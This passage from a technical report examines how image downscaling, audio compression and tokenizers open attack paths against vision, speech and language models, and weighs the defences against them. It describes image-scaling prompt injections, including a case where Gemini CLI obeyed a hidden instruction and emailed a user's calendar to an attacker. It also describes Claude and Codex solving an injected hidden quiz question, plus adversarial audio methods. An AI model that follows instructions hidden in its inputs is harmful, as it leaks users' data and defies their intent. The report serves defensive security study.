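More generally, if d stands for the changes to the pixels in a block, area scaling changes the output by the average of d. To make hidden content appear, an attacker needs a large average change that nobody notices at full size. This is impossible because the average of the changes can never exceed their average size:

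|average of d| ≤ average of |d|

To make visible content disappear, the changes only need to cancel out. In the example, −10 and +10 average to zero. Averaging therefore allows this effect, although it blocks the other. Removing detail too fine for the smaller image is also the purpose of an anti-aliasing filter.

Ordinary images have a milder version of this problem. Suppose a decimal point in a scanned table is a single black pixel on white paper, and area scaling shrinks the page by a factor of four in each direction. The block containing the point becomes one pixel with a value of 239, a grey barely distinguishable from white at 255. Averaging therefore weakens a real decimal point as much as it weakens an attacker's pixel. The median filter would remove the point altogether, because one odd pixel rarely affects a median.

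In principle, a model could still learn to tell 239 from 255. Cakiroglu and colleagues looked for the exact collisions described at the start of this report, which leave a model no difference to learn from. Common resizing programs store their kernel weights as whole numbers, so the arithmetic is exact until the final rounding. If a pattern of changes to an image adds up to exactly zero under those weights, the original and changed images produce identical model inputs. In a control experiment with 72 patterns that only nearly cancelled, about 1% of the output values still differed, and a model might in principle use that difference.

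Cakiroglu and colleagues prove that every downscaler of this type has patterns that cancel exactly. But some of these patterns would need values far beyond the pixel range of 0 to 255. For example, when bicubic scaling shrinks an image by a factor of 1.5, the smallest such pattern away from the image's edges would need changes of more than ten billion grey levels.

They checked 20 configurations, each combining a published model's bicubic resizing with a particular input and output size. Their method could construct colliding pairs in the 17 that reduced the image by a whole-number factor (2, 3, 4 or 6), but not in the three that used factors of 1.5 or 2.5. Four of the 20, including two of the three where the method failed, used image sizes that differ from the model's defaults.

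The three exceptions still have collisions, as all downscaling does, and rounding adds more by merging slightly different results. The finding is only that this method, which needs patterns that cancel exactly on any suitable picture, does not work for those three.

Changing the kernel doesn't solve the problem, because none of the four types that Cakiroglu and colleagues tried ruled out their construction at every scaling ratio. The plain average is the best protection against hidden pictures, but it was among the easiest cases for this construction, which needed changes of only one grey level at every ratio they could analyse. Lanczos scaling resisted the method at ratios up to about 3 but not at 6 or 8. The collisions also occurred with anti-aliasing switched on, in both Pillow and PyTorch's image library.

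Resizing every image in two ways would make collisions harder to arrange, because a pair built for one resizing method usually stops colliding under another, but it would not rule them out. One of the systems in the study already shrinks each picture by a factor of 2 for its tiles and 6 for its thumbnail, and the researchers constructed 20 pairs that collided in both.

The practical risk is smaller than the theorem might suggest. The researchers resized 200 benchmark images to a suitable size and added marks designed to disappear when the system resizes the image. At the contrast used in their main experiments, only 48 images produced an exact collision, and the marks were clearly legible at full size in only eight of those. Lossy compression before the image reaches the model, such as JPEG, also removes the guarantee that two images will collide. The construction does not work when a system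 passes images on at their original size.

When detail has disappeared, the system has to go back to the original image, but it is hard to know when and where to look. Cakiroglu and colleagues studied this with a vision-language model that judged 1,280 steps of reasoning about images. Giving it a sharper crop from the centre of each image lowered its average score by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. Choosing the best of ten crops with hindsight raised the score by 0.035, so a closer look can help if it is in the right place. But none of the automatic methods that used only the downscaled image could reliably tell when a closer look was needed.

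## Image resizing in assistants and agents

When Lohn warned about downscaling attacks in *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020), the usual target was a classifier, and any harm depended on what someone did with the wrong label.

Downscaling an image can reveal hidden text as well as a hidden picture. Vision-language models can read that text, so attackers can use it for prompt injection. An agent, meaning a model that can use tools such as email or a web browser, may then carry out the hidden instruction.

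This can happen only if the text appears in the model's copy of the image, the model follows it, and the surrounding software allows the action. The scaler affects only whether the text appears.

### A calendar sent to a stranger

The security firm Trail of Bits (2025), in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, hid instructions in images that looked harmless at full size. The attack worked on Gemini's web interface, API and command-line tool (Gemini CLI). It also worked on Vertex AI Studio (Google's site for developers), Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an assistant from another company. The software around a model may shrink a large upload even if the model doesn't require it.

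The most serious result involved Gemini CLI, which developers use from a terminal. A user gave it an innocent-looking image, and the downscaled copy contained an instruction. The model followed the instruction and used Zapier, a service that connects apps, to email data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker. Gemini CLI did not show a preview of the smaller image or ask for confirmation.

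Trail of Bits had to work out each system's scaling method before attacking it, and it reports no success rate or number of attempts for any of these products. The demonstration shows that the whole sequence can work in commercial software, but not how reliably it works.

### The setting that skipped the question

Gemini CLI uses outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. Each service has a "trust" setting. According to Gemini CLI's documentation, it is off by default, and turning it on skips every confirmation for that service's tools. Trail of Bits used Zapier's default configuration, which turned it on. The victim in the demonstration therefore hadn't chosen anything unusual, but under Google's default, Gemini CLI would have asked before using Zapier.

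Neither Trail of Bits nor SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* includes a statement from Google, Zapier or Genspark. Google's documentation still offered the trust setting in November 2026. The closest thing to a fix is described on Gemini CLI's *Trusted Folders* page. The program prompts users to choose whether to trust a folder before it loads the folder's settings, and it warns them if those settings approve tools automatically. MCP services don't connect in an untrusted folder.

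This would have stopped the calendar theft only if the user had been working in an untrusted folder. People normally trust their own project folders, and a hostile image can get into one by email or download. The page also describes the feature as off by default. The Hacker News (2026) reports an April update that requires a folder to be explicitly trusted before Gemini CLI reads its configuration files, but Google made that change to fix a separate flaw.

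Google has also pointed to sandboxing, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer. In a statement quoted by SC Media about another Gemini CLI flaw, Google's disclosure team called "robust, multi-layered sandboxing" the centre of the tool's security model. The researchers who found that flaw noted that Gemini CLI runs without a sandbox by default. A sandbox might not have prevented the calendar theft, because the data left through an online service that the user had deliberately connected.

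### Instructions that appear at 64 pixels

Zhao and colleagues measured how often a hidden instruction becomes readable to a model when an image shrinks. They made 300 test images by combining 30 instructions with 10 kinds of highly textured scene, such as dense foliage and woven fabric. They showed the images to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash at 512 by 512 pixels and again at 64 by 64.

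An attack counted as successful if the model reported the instruction at the smaller size but not at the larger one. The success rate averaged 58.75% and ranged from 54% to 63% across the four models. The better of two existing image generators reached 41.08%, so a specialized method isn't necessary for much of the effect.

Success fell steeply when the images shrank less:

| Size after shrinking | Scaling ratio | Average success |
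| --- | --- | --- |
| 64 × 64 | 8 | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 4 | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 2.3 | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 1.5 | 5.60% |

Zhao and colleagues call the 64-pixel version a stress test, and even the old classifier VGG19 takes larger images. Every test image started at 512 by 512 pixels, so the final size and the scaling ratio changed together, and the results don't show which of them matters. The team also shrank the images before sending them to the models, so the experiment tests whether models can read the small versions but not whether the companies' own software would produce them.

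Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, judged whether each description contained the hidden instruction. It received the description and the instruction, but not the image. If Gemini found no match at 512 by 512, the text may have been illegible, or the model describing the image may have overlooked it or left it out of its answer. No human viewers took part, and Zhao and colleagues explicitly do not claim that people couldn't see the text.

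People might well see the instruction in some of the images. It survives heavy downscaling, so it must be present in the broad pattern of light and dark. Squinting, stepping back or looking at a thumbnail blurs the fine texture much as a scaler does. Quiring and colleagues' tests with volunteers are better evidence about human viewers, but those tests used a different kind of hidden picture.

The success rate also depends on how strictly one scores the answers. In a separate experiment on defences, Zhao and colleagues scored the same 70 attacks in two ways. Under their main method, 61.4% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 15.7% under a stricter method that required an exact match.

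In the same experiment, the usual defences against hidden pictures made almost no difference. Without a defence, 68 of 100 attacks succeeded. The success rate was 67% with either area scaling or a median filter, and 69% with JPEG compression followed by area scaling. Averaging probably preserves these instructions because, unlike the hidden pictures, they don't depend on a few pixels.

### From reading to acting

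A model may read an instruction without following it. Zhao and colleagues placed their images on web pages and let two agents use the pages. Gemini 3 Flash reported the hidden instruction in 67.67% of runs, compared with 37.33% in the baseline condition, and GPT-4o reported it in 30.33%, compared with 12.67%.

Harmful actions remained rare with the hidden text, occurring in 4.00% of Gemini 3 Flash's runs (2.33% in the baseline) and 3.67% of GPT-4o's (1.67% in the baseline). If each rate covers all 300 cases, the increase is only five or six runs per agent, which could be chance. In runs where the agent reported the instruction, Gemini 3 Flash acted on it about 6% of the time and GPT-4o about 12%.

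*Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) reports far higher success against Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its evidence is weak. The study used 20 images and one model. The abstract gives a success rate of 84.5%, while the results section gives 87% and 91% for two versions of the attack. The paper also reports fewer queries than rounds per attack, although each round needs a query. Zeeshan and Satti call the changes to the images imperceptible but did not test this with viewers. The typical change was 18 to 22 grey levels, larger than in the best-hidden images that Quiring and colleagues tested.

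### Whether secrecy helps

A scaling attack has to be designed for the scaling method its target uses. Trail of Bits inferred each product's method from its behaviour, as Xiao and colleagues had done with cloud services in 2019, so a company can't rely on keeping its image processing secret.

*Steal the Patch Size* uses only a model's answers to ordinary questions to infer whether the model resizes every image to one fixed size, what that size is, and how finely it divides the image before processing it. The researchers applied the method to several GPT and Claude models and tested it on open Qwen models, whose published settings allow a direct check. They estimate that a small-scale version costs $10 to $50 per model.

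Knowing the settings gave their attacks a modest advantage. The attacks used adversarial examples rather than hidden text, and 78.5% of these fooled GPT-4o without being tailored to its image processing, compared with 86.5% when tailored. For Claude 3.7, tailoring raised the rate from 13.5% to 18.5%. Keeping the settings secret would therefore have left most of the success rate intact for both models. Secrecy probably matters more against older scaling attacks.

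The paper suggests that companies vary the processing at random. It acknowledges that its method may find no answer if a system does this or crops images based on their content. But random changes don't necessarily stop an attack. When Zhao and colleagues covered randomly chosen parts of each image, the success rate stayed at 68%.

Secrecy also hinders defenders, because a company that builds a product on someone else's model can't show its users an accurate preview if it doesn't know how the provider processes images.

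### Size limits and previews

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the dimensions of uploads instead of downscaling them. If the limit is no higher than the size the model accepts, images don't need to be downscaled, so a scaling attack has no resizing step to exploit. A higher limit only reduces the scaling ratio.

The drawback is that users have to shrink large photographs themselves, and a scanned page may become illegible. Their own software might also use a weak scaler, but they can look at the result before uploading it.

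Trail of Bits advises against looking for the least vulnerable scaling algorithm. The advice undervalues robust scaling as a defence against hidden pictures, but it is sound for the instructions that Zhao and colleagues tested.

Where downscaling is unavoidable, Trail of Bits recommends that every product, including command-line tools, show users the image that the model receives. *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems*, the abstract of a 2025 Black Hat Europe talk on the attack, also lists this among its defences. Vertex AI Studio instead displayed the full-size image.

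A preview works only if somebody looks at it. It is reasonable to expect this of a person who uploads one photograph, but not of someone whose agent is browsing hundreds of web pages unattended. If a system uses tiles and a thumbnail, an accurate preview would also have to show several images. Trail of Bits didn't test how often users would notice a hidden instruction in a preview.

### Comparing several sizes

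Software can look for the mismatch instead. Zhao and colleagues' detector, ScaleGuard, has a model read an image at full size and in nine smaller versions. It rejects the image if the smaller versions consistently show text that was absent at full size.

ScaleGuard cut the number of successful attacks from 43 to 17 out of 70. The attacker then got access to the detector and one round of adaptation. On 40 new attacks, ScaleGuard cut the number of successes from 17 to 6, but it rejected 27.5% of the attacks, down from 40% in the first test. A real attacker could adapt for more than one round.

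ScaleGuard rejected none of the 70 clean images in the main test. With so few images, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 4%, which would be far too high for a busy service. The detector also has to process ten versions of every image, and Zhao and colleagues don't report how long this takes.

Zeeshan and Satti also recommend checks at several sizes, but they didn't test any. Requiring the model's answer to stay the same at every size would probably reject many harmless images, because models make more mistakes when detail is missing. *Res-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for this problem, identifies resolutions at which models start to fail. ScaleGuard partly avoids false alarms by reacting only to text that appears as an image shrinks, so small print that disappears doesn't trigger it, but it would also miss a hidden picture without text.

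### Asking before acting

Trail of Bits considers all of these measures secondary. In its view, the strongest protection is a system designed to limit every kind of prompt injection, in which text in an image can't start a sensitive action without the user's explicit confirmation. Its article includes no experiment comparing the defences.

Its own demonstration supports the argument. If Zapier's trust setting had been off, Gemini CLI would have asked for permission before sending the calendar data, and an attentive user could have refused. A better scaler might have stopped that image, but the same instruction could have arrived in another form.

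Attackers already hide instructions in text, and changing how a system resizes images would not stop those attacks. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes similar hidden instructions that another company, Barracuda, found in emails.

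Images can also cause unwanted actions without containing any readable text. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which specially altered pictures made models use tools that the user hadn't asked for. A detector that looks for words would miss these pictures, but a confirmation step could still catch the action.

But confirmation relies on users' patience. Gemini CLI lets them approve an action once, always allow that tool, or always allow every tool from the service. A hurried user who picks the last option recreates the conditions of the calendar theft. In the Google developer forum post *How to auto-approve specific local MCP tools (bypass “Accept” prompt) in Antigravity?*, a user complains that constant requests to approve a harmless logging tool make unattended work impossible.

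Asking only about sensitive actions would reduce interruptions, but somebody has to decide which actions are sensitive. The Black Hat abstract mentions an alternative called the action selector pattern, in which a model can only choose from a fixed list of permitted actions. This limits the damage without relying on anyone's attention, but it makes the agent less flexible.

A more basic problem is that an attack may not need any sensitive action. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes giving Claude and Codex a PDF of an algebra quiz with five ordinary questions and a sixth that was invisible on the page but available to software that extracts text. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document but solved the extra problem anyway. They were only writing the answer sheet their user had asked for, so there was no suspicious action to confirm.

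Trail of Bits is therefore probably right about data theft through tools, where a well-placed confirmation blocks the harm however the instruction arrived. The argument doesn't extend to wrong answers, because an assistant that describes a sheep when the scaler has hidden the real picture takes no action that needs confirmation. Only a change to the front end can correct its input.

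## Audio resampling, compression and audio tokens

After a microphone's converter digitizes sound, software resamples the recording to the rate the speech model expects, often compresses it for transmission, and then converts it into a spectrogram or a sequence of audio tokens. Each step loses information, which may include noise added by an attacker, so researchers have tested these steps as defences. They stop many attacks designed without these steps in mind, but far fewer by adaptive attackers.

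### Sampling rates and band limits

Phones commonly record 44,100 or 48,000 samples a second, while speech models usually take fewer. *Probing the Robustness Properties of Neural Speech Codecs* (Tseng and Harwath, 2025) compares five neural codecs, three of which take 24,000 samples a second and two 16,000. At 16,000 samples a second, nothing above 8 kHz can reach the model. The traditional telephone codec, G.711, takes 8,000 samples a second, so it carries nothing above 4 kHz.

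Resampling needs an anti-aliasing filter, just as image downscaling does. Without a filter, a program that went from 48,000 to 16,000 samples per second by keeping every third sample would turn a 10 kHz tone into a false 6 kHz tone. There seems to be no published study of how many deployed speech systems resample without an adequate filter, or of how an attacker could exploit this. The weakness would probably be milder than in images, because audio resampling skips values along one dimension instead of two.

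Audio is also often compressed before it reaches the model. Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026) report in *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* that messaging apps re-encode voice notes with the Opus codec, internet calls use Opus or G.711, and streaming services convert uploads to AAC or MP3. The company that runs the model may control none of these steps.

### Sounds that people don't notice

Lossy audio codecs save space by discarding sound that people are unlikely to hear. The quietest sound a person can detect depends on its frequency and on what else is playing. *Dompteur* (2021) illustrates this with a 1 kHz tone, which raises the hearing threshold for frequencies around it. A faint tone that is audible in silence can therefore become inaudible next to a louder one. This effect, called masking, also works across time. *Imperio* (2019) cites MP3 as the best-known application of masking.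 MP3 estimates the hearing thresholds from moment to moment and stores little or nothing of the sound below them.

A speech model has no such thresholds unless its designers add them. Many models take as input a mel spectrogram, the table of frequency-band energies for each frame from the speech pipeline described earlier. Taking logarithms of these energies gives faint sounds a large influence, because a rise from a thousandth to a hundredth of the maximum energy changes the logarithm as much as a rise from a tenth to the maximum. So a masked sound can change the model's input without a listener noticing, which is another example of a split.

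In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) used MP3's model of hearing to make adversarial noise much harder to hear. This suggests MP3 compression as an obvious defence, because it should delete noise that people can't hear.

### MP3 and downsampling as defences

Andronic, Kürzinger and colleagues (2020), in *MP3 Compression To Diminish Adversarial Noise in End-to-End Speech Recognition*, found that MP3 compression helped only a little against adversarial noise. Their recognizer had a character error rate of 17.8% on clean speech and 70.5% when they altered the features it computes from the sound. Turning the altered features back into audio lowered the rate to 62.2% before any compression, and MP3 at 24 kilobits per second (kbps) lowered it to 57.4%. MP3 accounts for less than 5 points of the 13-point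 drop.

The experiment also did not test the idea that MP3 deletes hidden noise, because the noise was stronger than the speech in most of the uncompressed samples.

MP3 compression also raised the error rate on speech with a little white noise, from 19.1% to 29.1%. Training on compressed audio avoids most of this increase, since a recognizer trained on 24 kbps MP3 files had an error rate of only 20.2% on clean speech in the same format. Under attack, it still got 55.3% of characters wrong.

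Downsampling is an even simpler defence. The software lowers the sampling rate, which removes the high frequencies, and then raises it again. Published results disagree sharply:

- In *ALIF* (2024), 38.64% of attacks still worked after downsampling to 12 kHz. The test used only about ten recordings.
- Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, report that more than 95% of theirs survived at 10, 12 and 14 kHz.
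- In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025), small changes of sampling rate stopped none of the attacks delivered as digital files, but all of those that an iPhone had recorded from the air.

Downsampling to 12 kHz removes only frequencies above 6 kHz, so it can't remove hostile changes at the lower frequencies that carry most of speech. How well it works therefore depends on the attack, which helps explain the disagreement. A success rate measured against one attack is weak evidence about another. The iPhone result suggests that a microphone and a room also degrade the hostile audio, which uploading a file avoids.

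### WaveGuard

*WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) uses these transformations to detect attacks rather than to repair recordings. It transcribes each recording twice, once as received and once after a transformation, and flags the recording if the two transcripts differ by more than a set amount. This works because mild distortion usually leaves the transcript of ordinary speech unchanged but tends to disrupt the transcript of an adversarial command.

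They tried five transformations. The three simple ones are downsampling, rounding each sample to 6 bits, and weakening the highest and lowest frequencies. The fourth reduces the recording to a mel spectrogram and rebuilds the sound from that. The spectrogram leaves out the phase, the exact timing of the waves within each band, so the program has to estimate it.

The fifth, linear predictive coding (LPC), uses a simple model of the human vocal tract. It describes each sample x(n) as a weighted sum of the previous p samples plus a remainder:

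x(n) = a₁x(n−1) + a₂x(n−2) + … + aₚx(n−p) + e(n)

The weights a₁ to aₚ describe the shape of the vocal tract during a 25-millisecond window. The program keeps these weights and replaces the remainder e(n) with random noise. The rebuilt speech sounds rough but keeps its phonetic content.

Hussain and colleagues measured detection with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean recording (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation). Every transformation scored at least 0.91 in tests with 100 recordings and four kinds of attack. Accuracy ranged from 83% to 92% on the hardest attack to detect, which only garbles the transcript.

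The attackers then took the defence into account and tried to make both transcripts show the same false command. The table compares the scores for attacks of this type on the same recognizer, Mozilla's DeepSpeech:

| Transformation | AUC, attacker unaware of the defence | AUC, adaptive attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Downsampling and restoring | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Rounding to 6 bits | 0.99 | 0.11 |
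| Filtering | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Mel spectrogram and back | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| LPC | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The three simple transformations failed completely. Scores below 0.5 mean the attacks looked more normal than genuine speech. The other two failed only when the attack was allowed much louder noise, about 15 decibels below the speech for the mel spectrogram and 17 for LPC. By comparison, background noise in a quiet room is about 31 decibels below a person talking.

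So a defence that keeps only the parts of the audio that matter for speech forces attackers to change those parts, and people can hear the changes. This is the best result for a purely digital audio defence in this group of studies, though it comes from tests on one older recognizer with one method of adapting the attack. Audible noise is also an obstacle only where somebody is listening, and nobody may be listening on an automated telephone line. WaveGuard would probably miss the ultrasonic commands described earlier, because the microphone turns them into actual speech and the two transcripts would then agree.

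### Why a failed attack proves little

Many adversarial attacks rely on gradients, which measure how the model's output would respond to a tiny change in each input number. Rounding hides this information. If a program rounds to the nearest hundred, 240 and 241 both become 200, so the gradient is zero and the input seems to have no influence, even though the output jumps to 300 when the input reaches 250. Rounding therefore stops the usual search for harmful inputs from working, but it doesn't remove those inputs.

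In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on blocked or misleading gradients. An attacker can get around such a defence by estimating the missing information another way. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three causes of these gradient problems: steps such as rounding that have no useful gradient, random changes to the input or model, and long chains of computation in which the gradient becomes too small or too large to use.

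The 2018 paper also listed warning signs of gradient obfuscation, and developers began to treat their absence as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, showed that the signs do not cover every case, so their absence does not prove that a defence is sound.

Audio codecs round heavily, so the warning applies directly to them. In *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018), Carlini and Wagner had already made adversarial audio that still worked after MP3 compression. The distortion had to be about 15 decibels louder, or between five and six times the amplitude, which made the attack easier to hear.

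*Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) reports a much larger comparison, testing 22 transformations, including Opus, Speex, AMR, AAC and MP3, on systems that identify people by voice. Most became ineffective against adaptive attackers, but some codecs resisted the usual workaround for blocked gradients. Those codecs may offer real protection, or the workaround may suit them badly. The most robust defence combined a new way of compressing the features with adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked examples. Compared with adversarial training alone, it raised accuracy by 13.62% and made attacks require about a hundred times more effort.

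JPEG compression has a similar history. It discards fine image detail that people hardly notice, and researchers proposed it for removing adversarial noise, but Hussain and colleagues count it among the image defences that adaptive attackers can bypass. Newer compressors based on neural networks may do better. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) attacked several of these and broke the ones whose output looked unrealistic, while the ones that produced realistic pictures were much more resistant. They conclude that blocked gradients do not explain the difference. Their result is encouraging, but it concerns adversarial noise, and JPEG did nothing against the hidden instructions that Zhao and colleagues tested.

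### From sound to tokens

Some audio language models read continuous features similar to a spectrogram. Others use a speech tokenizer, which turns sound into a sequence of whole numbers that a language model can process like text tokens. A neural network first converts each short stretch of sound into a list of numbers. The tokenizer then finds the nearest entry in a fixed table, called a codebook, and outputs that entry's number.

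Many neural codecs use several codebooks in turn. The first codebook supplies the entry q₁ nearest to the network's output r₁, and the second encodes the remainder, r₂ = r₁ − q₁. Each further codebook refines the result. A codec with k codebooks of C entries each, producing f frames a second, needs f · k · log₂C bits per second.

*StableToken* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tokenizer with one codebook of 8,192 entries that produces 25 tokens a second. Each token carries 13 bits, for a total of 325 bits per second. Ordinary 16-bit audio at 16,000 samples a second takes 256,000 bits per second, nearly 800 times as many. A huge number of different recordings must therefore share each token sequence, so one might expect tokenization to remove small disturbances.

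Nearly identical audio inputs often get different tokens because they fall on opposite sides of a boundary between codebook entries. Suppose a codebook has entries at 0 and 1. An input of 0.49 becomes 0, and an input of 0.51 becomes 1. The remainders passed to the next codebook are then 0.49 and −0.49, so the change spreads to later tokens.

### How stable the tokens are

Song and colleagues added noise to speech, keeping it mild enough that people could still understand the speech easily. They counted how many tokens they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the noisy sequence into the clean one, as a percentage of the clean sequence's length. Existing tokenizers averaged between 16% and 71%. The percentage rose with the number of codebooks. For the codec SpeechTokenizer, it was 27% with one codebook, 45% with three and 62% with eight.

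Their own design brought it down to 10%. Five small branches each propose all 13 bits of a token, and a majority vote decides each bit separately. In one example, three of the five branches proposed a wrong token, but their errors were in different bits, so the vote still produced the right token. During training, some branches received noisy audio and learned to agree with those that received clean audio. *Factorized Self-Supervised Speech Tokenization* (2026) reports another design that roughly halves token changes compared with its baselines.

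A changed token does not necessarily cause a misheard word, because neighbouring entries may stand for nearly the same sound. In Song and colleagues' tests, language models with different tokenizers transcribed clean speech about equally well, but when unfamiliar background noise was as strong as the speech, the word error rate was 20.34% with the new tokenizer and 29.94% with the baseline.

Tseng and Harwath found that the codec DAC coped best with noise at its highest bit rate, but another codec, EnCodec, preserved more of the useful information at 3 kbps. Neural codecs are nonlinear, like the microphone circuits described earlier, so encoding speech and noise together gives a different result from encoding them separately and adding the outputs. The codecs that were closest to linear tended to handle noise better.

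Park, Takamichi and colleagues (2026) studied 13 codecs in *Language-Statistical Analysis of Neural Audio Codec Tokens* and found that noise changed how often each token occurred, in ways that depended on the codec's design. They describe how codecs behave on audio unlike their training data as "insufficiently characterized". That description fits the field, since most of this evidence comes from openly available codecs and added noise, not from voice assistants in use.

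### Whether neural codecs remove hostile noise

Passing audio through a neural codec before recognition gave excellent initial results as a defence. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, EnCodec stopped almost every attack, but the attackers had not accounted for it.

Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, tested adaptive attackers too. They used OpenAI's recognizer Whisper, which had a word error rate of 5.25% on clean speech. MP3 ran at 8 kbps and the other codecs at about 4.5 kbps:

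| Codec before Whisper | Word error rate, attacker unaware of the codec | Word error rate, standard adaptive attack with a noise limit five times higher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 38.5% | not applicable |
| MP3 | 19.6% | 59.2% |
| Opus | 19.2% | 21.9% |
| EnCodec | 10.5% | 7.1% |
| DAC | 11.1% | 7.0% |
| Mimi | 8.9% | 7.0% |

The neural codecs' apparently good results in the right-hand column should arouse suspicion. A competent attacker who knows the defence and is allowed more noise can't do worse than one without those advantages, since they can still use the simpler attack. The standard adaptive attack evidently failed to search properly.

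Prescott and colleagues confirmed this by measuring how much progress each attack made towards its goal. The standard attack made little progress. A stronger attack, which took better account of how codecs choose their codebook entries, made far more progress and caused substantially more errors. It also removed most of the apparent advantage of using a medium number of codebooks, so the first test was not a good reason to choose that setting. Because the stronger attack works only on codecs with codebooks, it doesn't settle whether those codecs still protect better than MP3 and Opus.

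Compression can increase errors even when the attacker doesn't know about it. With a second recognizer, wav2vec 2.0, the attack caused only 10.1% errors without a codec. MP3 raised this to 17.5% and Opus to 16.7%, because the damage to the speech outweighed the protection. Roh and colleagues, who tested three audio language models, likewise conclude that lossy compression is not a reliable defence against adversarial audio.

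### Tokenizers that resist chosen noise

Stability under random noise is also a poor guide to stability under attack. In *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026) compared random noise with adversarial noise of the same energy. Random noise changed 56% of one tokenizer's output, and adversarial noise changed nearly 100%. With StableToken as the front end, a small language model scored 95.4 at recognizing spoken commands in random noise and 35.0 under attack.

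The attack also worked on commercial services whose internal workings the researchers could not see. On one set of English recordings, it raised the word error rate from 2% to 46% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini-transcribe and from 3% to 20% for Doubao, a Chinese service. These attacks garble the transcript but do not plant a chosen command. The speech had more than 40 times the energy of the noise, and listeners found the noise acceptable, though it may still have been audible.

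Ordinary clean-up of the audio helped only partly. On the recognizer VibeVoice-ASR, the attack raised the word error rate above 100%, compared with 1.4% for clean speech. Rates above 100% can occur when a recognizer inserts extra words. Resampling lowered the rate to 56%, and the best defence, which used a generative model to clean the sound, lowered it to 22%.

Zhang and colleagues therefore changed the tokenizer, training it to produce similar features for clean and noisy versions of the same speech, with Whisper's features as a reference. This raised the score under attack to 62.4, and further training on 2,000 attacked recordings raised it to 77.9, compared with 92.7 on clean speech. The improvement is large, but the second version was tested on the same kind of attack it had trained on, and the researchers do not report testing an attack designed for the new tokenizer.

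## Glitch tokens

Text tokenizers normally keep every character, but a model can still misread a correctly tokenized word if it contains a glitch token. Glitch tokens are vocabulary entries that hardly ever occurred in the model's training text, so it never learned what they stand for. A model asked about one may answer with a different word, produce gibberish or stop.

Glitch tokens can arise when developers build the tokenizer from one collection of text and train the model on another. A string that is common in the first collection and rare in the second gets its own token, but that token gets hardly any training.

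### How a tokenizer gets its vocabulary

Most language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE). A program starts with single characters or bytes, finds the most common adjacent pair, and adds the merged pair to the vocabulary as a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the size the developers chose.

Suppose the text contains the word "cat" nine times, the username "zyx" seven times and the word "hat" five times:

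| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | New token | The three strings afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | a + t | 14 | at | c·at, z·y·x, h·at |
| 2 | c + at | 9 | cat | cat, z·y·x, h·at |
| 3 | z + y (tied with y + x) | 7 | zy | cat, zy·x, h·at |
| 4 | zy + x | 7 | zyx | cat, zyx, h·at |

If the program stops here, the username has its own token, while "hat" still takes two tokens. The program only counts occurrences, so a name that one person posted very often can rank above an ordinary word.

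Every "zy" in this text comes before an "x", so the tokenizer always merges it into "zyx", and the token "zy" never appears in the tokenized text. Standard BPE still keeps such fragments in the vocabulary. The tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order to new text.

### A vector for every token

A model's first layer looks up each token in a table and retrieves a list of numbers, called the token's vector or embedding. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, the table holds 768 numbers for each of 50,257 tokens, or about 38.6 million numbers. The vectors start out random, and training adjusts them until they help the model predict text.

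In most models, a training step improves a token's input vector only if the token occurs in that step's text. Otherwise the vector stays the same, or shrinks slightly towards zero if the developers use weight decay, a common routine that repeatedly shrinks the model's numbers. If the user called zyx never appears in the training text, the vector for "zyx" ends up close to its random start or close to zero. The vector for "zy" would stay almost untrained even if the model trained on the text that produced the token. When someone later types "zyx", the tokenizer works as designed, but the model looks up a vector that carries almost no information.

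An odd vocabulary entry isn't necessarily a glitch token. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) found groups of ethically concerning entries in the vocabulary of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small Chinese model. The model's weights suggested that these entries had occurred often in training, whereas glitch tokens typically occur rarely or never.

### The discovery

Rumbelow and Watkins, in *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, describe how they came across glitch tokens in January 2023. They were sorting the vectors of GPT-2 and GPT-J, an open model with the same vocabulary, into clusters of related words. The tokens nearest the middle of the clusters were often the same few strange strings, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp". (The space at the front is part of the token.)

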